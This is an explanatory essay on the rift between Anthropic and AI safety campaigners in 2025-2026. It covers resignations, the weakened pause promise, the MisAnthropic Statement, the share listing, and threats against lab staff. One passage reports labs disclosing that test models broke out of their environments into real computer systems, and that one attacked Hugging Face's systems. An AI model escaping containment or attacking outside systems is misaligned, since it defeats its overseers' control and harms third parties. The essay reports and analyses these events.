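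One reader replied that all this fully justified not taking the job, and that he could have campaigned for an international treaty instead. Another pointed out that he had considered the objections and weighed them differently.

A more serious problem is that the case depends on what Anthropic does when safety would be very expensive. Carlsmith thought a time might come when the company should drop out of the race alone, and he wished he were more confident that it would. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic crippling its own business. A reader asked what conditions should make it drop out, which the essay did not specify. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, had earlier given his own answer to a similar question. He said clear signs that a very powerful AI was malign would be enough, but in doubtful cases the decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade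 anyone else to act. That view is reasonable, but it gives outsiders no commitment they can hold the company to.

Owning shares in Anthropic makes the problem worse. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he would accept shares that would lose value if he reported that a model was unsafe, which his work might show. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to reconsider once he knew the job. He favoured the right kind of global ban, but he hadn't signed the 2025 statement because he was unsure what kind of public support it should require.

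### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

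In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a long public post. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no other company to be as responsible. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

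Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which makes it hard to argue that he was protecting an investment. The timing doesn't show that he was right, and a resignation that attracts more than 115 million views can also benefit the person who resigns.

His exit also encouraged colleagues to speak up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he later said he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future ones that improve themselves. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees at AI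 companies tended to be more concerned.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks described the danger in similar terms, but only Coxon left. Like the dissenters in the earlier worked example, they may have disagreed only about what they could achieve outside Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks may think they can do more with access to the models.

### Calls to slow down

By then the labs' own leaders were also asking for a slowdown. Around the time of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post calling racing towards recursive self-improvement risky. Nolan reports that Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules that might cover every company. On 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

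Amodei published his own call that month, warning that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes this warning against him, alongside Anthropic's statement that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves".

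This could be hypocrisy, but it could also be a commitment problem. If every lab would prefer a slower race but none trusts the others to slow down, each can sincerely ask for rules while continuing at full speed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that make its competitors stop too. He and Amodei both say they want the whole industry to be more careful, but they disagree about whether Anthropic should go first. Carlsmith answered that some competitors would push ahead whatever anyone else did, so stopping alone would achieve little.

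### The leaked bill

If Anthropic kept racing only because no law restrained its rivals, the law it asked for should show how much restraint it wanted. On 16 October, Politico reported on a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to the Future of Life Institute, experts overwhelmingly criticised the draft for weakening state efforts and failing to protect people adequately against catastrophic risk.

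The institute saw a pattern. It said Anthropic had also refused to back a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed key provisions. But the institute is one of the company's critics, so its summary of expert opinion may not be neutral.

A pragmatist could defend both choices by saying that a weak law protects people better than a strong bill that fails. That argument is good when the alternative is no law, but weaker if the new law would undercut state laws, because people could end up with less protection than before. A company that drafts rules for its own industry also can't expect people to assume it made every concession for political reasons.

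### The MisAnthropic Statement

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety brought lab leaders, including Anthropic's, together with critics. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published a statement against the company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center joined a coalition, but Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the center organised the effort. About 430 people had signed the statement by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* ("Just in time for the stock market launch", 2026).

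*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The signatories call on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

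Some signatories are clearly purists. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Tegmark, and the leaders of several PauseAI groups, which campaign for a halt to frontier development. But Guillaume Verdon also signed, and he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and generally opposes regulating it. So did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. His company distributes open AI models, and one of the labs' test models had attacked its systems that summer. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company, signed as well. The philosopher Émile Torres, another signatory, opposes effective altruism itself and calls it a dangerous cult in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026).

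The phrase "self-serving regulation" helps explain how they could all sign. Campaigners for a pause can take it to mean that Anthropic lobbied for laws that were too weak, and opponents of regulation can take it to mean laws that would burden smaller rivals. The Future of Life Institute quoted a different version that day, with a demand to "curb Anthropic's political influence", so the organisers may have revised the text late. The list is good evidence that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but it doesn't show how many want AI development to stop.

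Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has said that some groups were afraid to sign. As an organiser, he has a reason to explain absences this way, but Tegmark's account of the 2025 statement gives the claim some support. Tegmark said that an employee of a top company had cited fear for his career as his reason for not signing. But the OpenAI employee who declined to sign that statement encouraged colleagues to sign if they agreed with it, and knew of nobody who had suffered for signing an earlier petition.

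### Why they singled out Anthropic

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says people often ask her why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse companies. In *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed"), she answers that it does the same harm as the others and adds one of its own by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. Tegmark singles out Anthropic for a different reason, which is that he considers it the worst offender on recursive self-improvement. He says its executives warn of extinction in public while telling investors that their lead is a competitive advantage. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company disclosed in its share prospectus that Claude was writing over 90 percent of its own code.

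This approach could drive investors, customers and staff from Anthropic to a lab that takes fewer precautions. Even Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's. Elmore's argument is strongest if Anthropic's reputation makes the race acceptable to people who would otherwise oppose it, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### The listing and the company's answer

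Coxon spoke at the protest on 19 November. In New York, Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Nasdaq that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November.

A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to start "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful, and to show that a careful company can succeed commercially. The spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

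The company's answer is a fair summary of the strategy it began with, and the company's success gives that answer some support. But the critics' main charge is that this success is speeding up the race, and Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation doesn't show otherwise.

### Why the community divided

No vote or founding document marks this break. The community was never one organisation, and people such as Carlsmith and Hubinger still belong to both sides in some sense. The break is no longer amicable, though it has been orderly apart from threats by a few activists.

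The clearest cause is that a vague goal turned into a series of decisions:

| Statement | What signatories supported | Position of the labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Several chiefs signed |
| 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | No US frontier lab chief signed, by Tegmark's account |
| 2026 | Rejecting Anthropic's claim to be safe and its pursuit of power | Anthropic was the target |

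Anthropic and its critics in the safety community stayed divided even though they shared opponents, so a weakening enemy doesn't explain the timing of the break. That September, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Anthropic had also fallen out with its own industry. In July it was the only frontier lab that refused to sign an open letter led by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. But the campaigners had reason to feel that they were gaining ground. In the same November issue, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation and that safety advocates were clashing over strategy.

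Anthropic's growth probably contributed. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its original culture. But newcomers don't always weaken a founding commitment. Coxon, for example, had joined so recently that none of his shares had vested.

Money ties the two sides together and also makes them suspicious of each other. According to *Neuron Makers*, an unsigned online history, the programmer Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which now condemns the company despite his early investment.

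The staff's shares may matter more from now on. An Anthropic employee wrote in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that when relatively early employees give shares to charity, the company adds three dollars for every dollar given, on up to half of their holding. Someone with $4 million in shares could give $2 million and direct $8 million in total. If the share price then fell by the same percentage as Anthropic's market value did in November, that $8 million would shrink to about $4.5 million. Groups that hope for such gifts have a reason to want the company to do well, or at least to avoid offending its staff.

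Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them. The donors could answer that much of the research and campaigning wouldn't happen without their money. One way to test Williams's claim would be to check whether groups that receive this money criticise Anthropic less often than similar groups that don't, and whether they already did so before receiving it.

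## Threats and violence at the edge of the AI safety movement

The AI safety community's break with Anthropic has not been violent, but since 2025 several people have threatened staff at AI companies, and prosecutors accuse one man of trying to kill Sam Altman. He has pleaded not guilty and was still awaiting a preliminary hearing in July 2026. Most of the other incidents are allegations that no court has tested.

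### PauseAI expels the founders of Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). An open letter from the Future of Life Institute inspired the name, and the institute is now the group's largest funder. Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, but PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out."

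The two groups want much the same thing, so "purist" and "pragmatist" don't fit them well. Elmore, a purist about Anthropic, is cautious about tactics. Politicians may be less willing to meet a group that breaks the law, and she was on her way to a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. But she also described her work as "democratic change through democratic means", which is a principle as well as a tactic.

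Supporters of civil disobedience can point to the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement, which both used arrests to win attention. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He thought activists put pressure on a company by "coming every day, by actually being annoying". But a hunger strike is legal, so activists can apply this kind of pressure without breaking the law.

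In February 2025 police arrested Stop AI protesters for locking the front doors of an OpenAI office, according to *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*, a repost of a WIRED article. That December officers jailed Reichstadter for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. He had also gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. It accepts people with many different worries about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Its split was over methods, on which it is strict, as Zald and Ash would expect, though one small group is weak support for their argument.

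### The lockdown of November 2025

Stop AI then had its own dispute about how far to go. During an argument with Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence and allegedly assaulted Hall. Kirchner then disappeared.

On Friday 21 November 2025, callers told San Francisco police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its staff in the city to stay inside, to take off their badges when they left, and to avoid clothes with its logo. A member of its communications team wrote that the man had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to a WIRED report reposted in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025).

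Goldman mentions no attack that day and no charge against Kirchner over the alleged threat. He was still missing in April 2026.

Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after the lockdown, and again after the attack on Altman's home. Stop AI added in April that it had removed both its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to non-violence. Perkoski found that armed groups that split off over strategy tended to become more lethal. Stop AI also split off over strategy, but it was unarmed, and its current leaders kept to peaceful protest.

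Expelling someone protects a group's rules and reputation, but it also separates that person from colleagues who might have restrained them. If the allegations about Kirchner are true, two sets of colleagues had by then parted with him. Nobody can know whether he would have behaved differently if PauseAI had kept him, and keeping him might have endangered other members.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

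The most serious case began early on 10 April 2026. Villalobos (2026), writing under oath for the FBI, alleged in *Criminal Complaint* that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to a gate. Less than 90 minutes later, she alleged, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody reported an injury.

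Officers found an anti-AI document on him that named executives and investors. He wrote in it, according to Villalobos, that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and wanted others to commit similar crimes. One part dealt with the risk of human extinction from AI.

He faces charges in two courts:

| Court | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, and attempted arson | 19 years to life |
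| Federal | Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm, which in federal law can include an incendiary device | Up to 10 years |

The details of the state case come from prosecutors' statements in WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026), and those of the federal case come from *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The federal prosecutors noted that a complaint only alleges crimes and that the law presumes the defendant innocent.

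He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Much of the dispute is about his intent. Prosecutors can use the document as evidence that he meant to kill, but his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accused the authorities of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" case to win a billionaire's support. His motive also matters, because the US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to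 change public policy or coerce officials.

He may not have acted alone. Police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). But the call is weak evidence that she knew of any plan.

Both campaign groups said he had never been a member, though he had used their public forums. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over two years and said none contained an explicit call to violence. In one from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting, months before the attack.

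A ban like Stop AI's keeps talk of violence off a forum, but the person who wanted to discuss it may then go where nobody will argue with him. His question was ambiguous at the time, so it would be unfair to say the group missed a clear warning.

### Other threats against AI companies

San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope that had a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that he had to warn someone and that the executive was "going to be killed". The incident ended without violence or an arrest. That month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened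 employees' children as punishment for what he said was a theft.

In 2025 Anthropic reported to police that a user had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights", according to Common Dreams, which cites The San Francisco Standard. Anthropic did not give the police transcripts of the chats, so officers couldn't judge for themselves how serious he was.

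In December 2026, South Korean police searched the home of a man in his forties after a tip from the FBI, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). He had told Claude in November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. The chatbot's answers had frustrated him, and he was apparently joking, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Police found no explosives and closed the case, 齐鲁晚报's *韩国男子威胁炸AI公司遭上门搜查* (2026) reported.

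Cases like his are hard to avoid when a company tries to pick out the few dangerous people among many angry ones. Suppose 10,000 people make violent remarks about a company and 10 of them mean it. A screening system that finds 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag about 109 people, about 100 of them harmless. A company may still think screening is worthwhile, because a single attacker it misses could kill people.

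Screening also affects peaceful critics. The American Prospect reported that Anthropic is building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development and to predict incidents. The magazine relied on job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials, and Anthropic did not respond to its questions. The company has good reason to protect its staff after the events of 2025 and 2026, but lawful protesters who know it is watching them may trust it even less.

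### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both campaign groups critically, thinks the movement's leaders bear some responsibility. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* makes a similar argument about the lockdown. It reports that the activist had suggested almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing on earth.

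That reasoning is dangerous because almost any crime can seem small to someone who believes a company will kill everyone. But the belief doesn't lead to the crime by itself, because an attack would also have to reduce the risk. Killing one executive would leave the company, its rivals and their models in place, and would probably make the public less willing to listen to people who warn about AI. Most people who think the danger is extreme, including some who work at the labs, have not concluded that violence is justified.

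Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. He thinks ignoring their concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, violence. The industry's own language may also contribute. According to experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

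These claims are hard to test. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about extinction, but his lawyer says he was psychotic, and both could have contributed. Even if warnings slightly raise the risk of violence, that doesn't mean people should stop giving them, because governments can't act on a danger that nobody will describe. Campaigners can still describe it carefully, for instance by always saying what lawful action a frightened person can take.

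### How rare the incidents are

Only two of the reported incidents involve someone with a known connection to PauseAI or Stop AI:

| Incident | Reported link to either group | Reported legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude user's alleged threat to Amodei, 2025 | None | Anthropic told police |
| OpenAI lockdown, November 2025 | Stop AI co-founder | Allegation |
| Attack on Altman's home, April 2026 | Posted on both groups' forums | State and federal charges, not guilty plea to the state ones |
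| Man in Anthropic's lobby, April 2026 | None | No arrest |
| Job applicant's alleged threat, April 2026 | None | Allegation |
| South Korean man's threat, November 2026 | None | Case closed |

This list is incomplete, and journalists are more likely to notice politically motivated threats. The criminal cases against members of the group known as the Zizians should be counted separately, because that group broke away from the Bay Area's rationalist community, a circle devoted to clear reasoning, rather than from PauseAI or Stop AI.

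The share of the movement that these two people represent depends on whom one counts as a member. They would be 2 percent of a crowd of a hundred, about the size of November's peaceful protest outside Anthropic, but 0.002 percent of an online audience of 100,000. The online audience is the fairer comparison for Moreno-Gama, whose involvement with the groups was, by both groups' accounts, limited to posting on public forums. Kirchner helped found one of the groups, so the protest crowd is more relevant to him. Two cases are too few to show whether AI campaigners are more violent than other protesters.

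Even rare violence can badly harm a movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can bring attention that helps everyone, but that violence can make a whole movement "feel tarnished". Her example of a helpful flank was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked roads to demand home insulation. The group was unpopular, but her organisation credits it with raising the issue's profile, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Because Insulate Britain was disruptive but not violent, its success is little evidence of what a firebombing would do.

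### Whether violence grows as protest declines

The political scientists Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow studied Italian protest from 1966 to 1973 and found that violence grew among small groups as mass protest declined. One possible explanation is that the most committed people are the last to stop protesting. Peaceful protest may also give angry people an alternative to violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, gave this as a reason to keep organising after the attack on Altman's home.

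The AI safety movement doesn't fit the pattern well so far. PauseAI has grown from one protest in Brussels into a network with chapters in several countries, and the threats came while it was growing. Stop AI's trouble also came before its decline. Goldman writes that the group lost its momentum after Kirchner disappeared.

A growing movement can produce more attacks even if the share of sympathisers who turn to violence stays the same. If that share were one in 100,000, a movement of 100,000 would produce one attacker and a movement of a million would produce ten. Larger movements also attract more people whom no organiser has met.

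But the Italian pattern could apply later. If campaigners lost a major fight over regulation and most of them gave up, the few who remained might be more dangerous than the large crowd had been. If threats rose after such a defeat while protest attendance fell, that would support della Porta and Tarrow's finding, whereas a rise that followed public attention to AI would fit the growth explanation.

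A campaigner who expects superintelligence within three years may think the movement is failing even while it is growing quickly. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British abolitionists, but they needed twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery. If a sense of failure is what drives small groups to violence, the size of the movement's protests will be a poor guide to the risk.

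## Whether leaving early kept Anthropic to its founding aims

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI nearly two years before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product, so they could write their own rules before they had many customers and long before they had a share price to protect. Anthropic should therefore be a good test of whether leaving early helps preserve founding aims.

### The purpose and its guardians

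Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025. Anthropic's legal purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. It described its purpose in those words in 2023, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, repeats them. The wording is so general that almost nothing a lab might do would clearly violate it, so outsiders can't check Anthropic against it the way they can check a software license against the Open Source Definition. Disagreements about Anthropic are mostly about what "responsible" means.

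By default, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of such a company. The founders therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. They hold a special class of stock that lets them choose a majority of the board.

That majority was incomplete shortly before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust could fill four of the seven board seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

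The Trust's designers thought of it as an experiment, so they also built in an override. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows as the Trust gains power. Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated this arrangement above OpenAI's but noted that investors could end it.

The listing shifted power towards the founders. A company owned by the seven founders now holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, though not on the directors whom the Trust elects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety one.

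These rules protect Anthropic's aims fairly well against outside shareholders who want faster profits, but much less well if the founders themselves come to see those aims differently.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic put its more specific promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. In the original version, as PC Gamer quotes it, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

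The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it changed between versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, it could loosen them if any rival was about to pass a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The third version, of 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise.

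| Clause | Versions 1 and 2, 2023–25 | Version 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards weren't ready | Promised only while Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | An argument that risks were acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with such an argument recommended for the whole industry |
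| Safeguards already in place | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Less detailed | A risk report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. It also thought the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a new level, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

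Anthropic's remaining promise is narrow. Suppose it has a highly capable model and its nearest rival is six months behind. Anthropic has promised to delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. If the rival is only two weeks behind, the promise may require no delay at all, so it matters least when the race is closest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it has not committed to doing so.

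A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached either threshold. By the time of the listing, Claude was writing over 90 percent of the company's code, which is not enough by itself to reach either one.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they thought a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act, while a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead would get less attention.

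Anthropic had also let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments. Strictly, it had not, because it changed them before they required a sacrifice. As a result, nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

Anthropic specified in writing who can change its policy, whereas the Free Church's founders left judges to infer who could amend their principles. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The people whom the policy restrains can therefore propose loosening it. The Trust can't veto a change directly, though its power to replace directors gives it some influence.

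### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a large lead with the public. Anthropic released Claude the following March, and said in a statement of its views that month that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Holding Claude back is probably the best early evidence that the founders would give up business for their aims, although they couldn't have known how much business ChatGPT would win.

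The company's attitude to progress has since changed a great deal. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned around the end of August 2026. His *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus in much the same way. He says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it told investors it would otherwise lose to rivals.

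But Anthropic has also accepted the loss of a powerful customer to keep limits on Claude's use. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. That same week, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Keeping that promise might have made it fall behind its competitors.

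Amodei defended the company's record that October in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the two lists:

- Amodei's examples of costly decisions included strict filters against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model, the dispute with the Pentagon, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law.
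- Calvin's examples on the other side included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the weaker scaling policy and the leaked bill.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but regarded the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business. They are ordinary for a frontier lab in 2026, but would not have been for the company that held back Claude in 2022 and said it didn't want to speed up progress. Mowshowitz accepted that Amodei's examples involved large sacrifices by Anthropic, but thought that in several of them other considerations had forced it to act as it did.

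The most recent examples are closer to the founding aim. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. The delay is especially notable because no published promise seems to have required it. Its weight as evidence depends on how long it lasts and whether Anthropic sticks to it if rivals catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic commits to the evaluators in its prospectus but describes any wider slowdown as something the whole industry must do together.

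Zarkesh also cites a safety policy that he thinks gave way to competition. Anthropic had decided to stop offering "zero data retention", which lets business customers keep it from storing their data, and then reversed the decision. Ending the option was presumably a safety measure because stored data makes misuse easier to detect.

### The share listing

Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, puts Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, 19 November, at $1.3 trillion, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts it at about $1.75 trillion. Both can be right, because they seem to count different shares. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, explains that one method counts only existing shares, which the company estimated at about 13.1 billion shortly before the listing. The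 other, the fully diluted value, adds options and awards that may become shares. The reported $1.5 trillion at the offer price implies about 18.1 billion fully diluted shares.

| Shares counted | Value at the $83 offer price | Value at the $97.17 close |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares, about 13.1 billion | $1.09 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Fully diluted, about 18.1 billion | $1.50 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

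The same difference may explain much of the apparent fall afterwards. Nolan put the value at $1.76 trillion on the first day and closer to $1 trillion by late November. If the later figure counts only existing shares, the share price had fallen about 21 percent, not 43. The $8 million in the earlier example of an employee's charitable gift would then have shrunk to about $6.3 million rather than $4.5 million.

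Going public doesn't by itself break any founding promise, and the founders kept control. They plan to give away 80 percent of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They would still keep about $28 billion, and the charities' funding would also depend on the share price.

Anthropic's spending commitments may restrict it more than its shareholders do. Singh puts its computing and infrastructure commitments at about $900 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Some of those commitments may be flexible, but a company that has agreed to spend so much more than it earns would struggle to survive a long pause.

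### The "race to the top"

Amodei says the "race to the top" has always been Anthropic's strategy. The argument for it depends on five claims:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI soon, whatever a careful lab does.
2. Some of the most useful safety research requires frontier models.
3. Rivals and governments are more likely to copy a lab's precautions if it is at the frontier.
4. Those precautions reduce risk by more than the additional competition increases it.
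5. The lab will give up its position if keeping it becomes too dangerous.

In 2026, other companies would almost certainly continue developing AI without Anthropic. This was less certain in 2020, and Amodei had helped make it true by leading the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Campaigners for a halt object to treating it as fixed because an international agreement could change it.

Safety researchers plausibly also need frontier models, since they can't study dangerous behaviour in a system they can't use. But they don't have to work for a company that builds one. If companies give embedded evaluators good access, outsiders could do some of the same research without adding another competitor.

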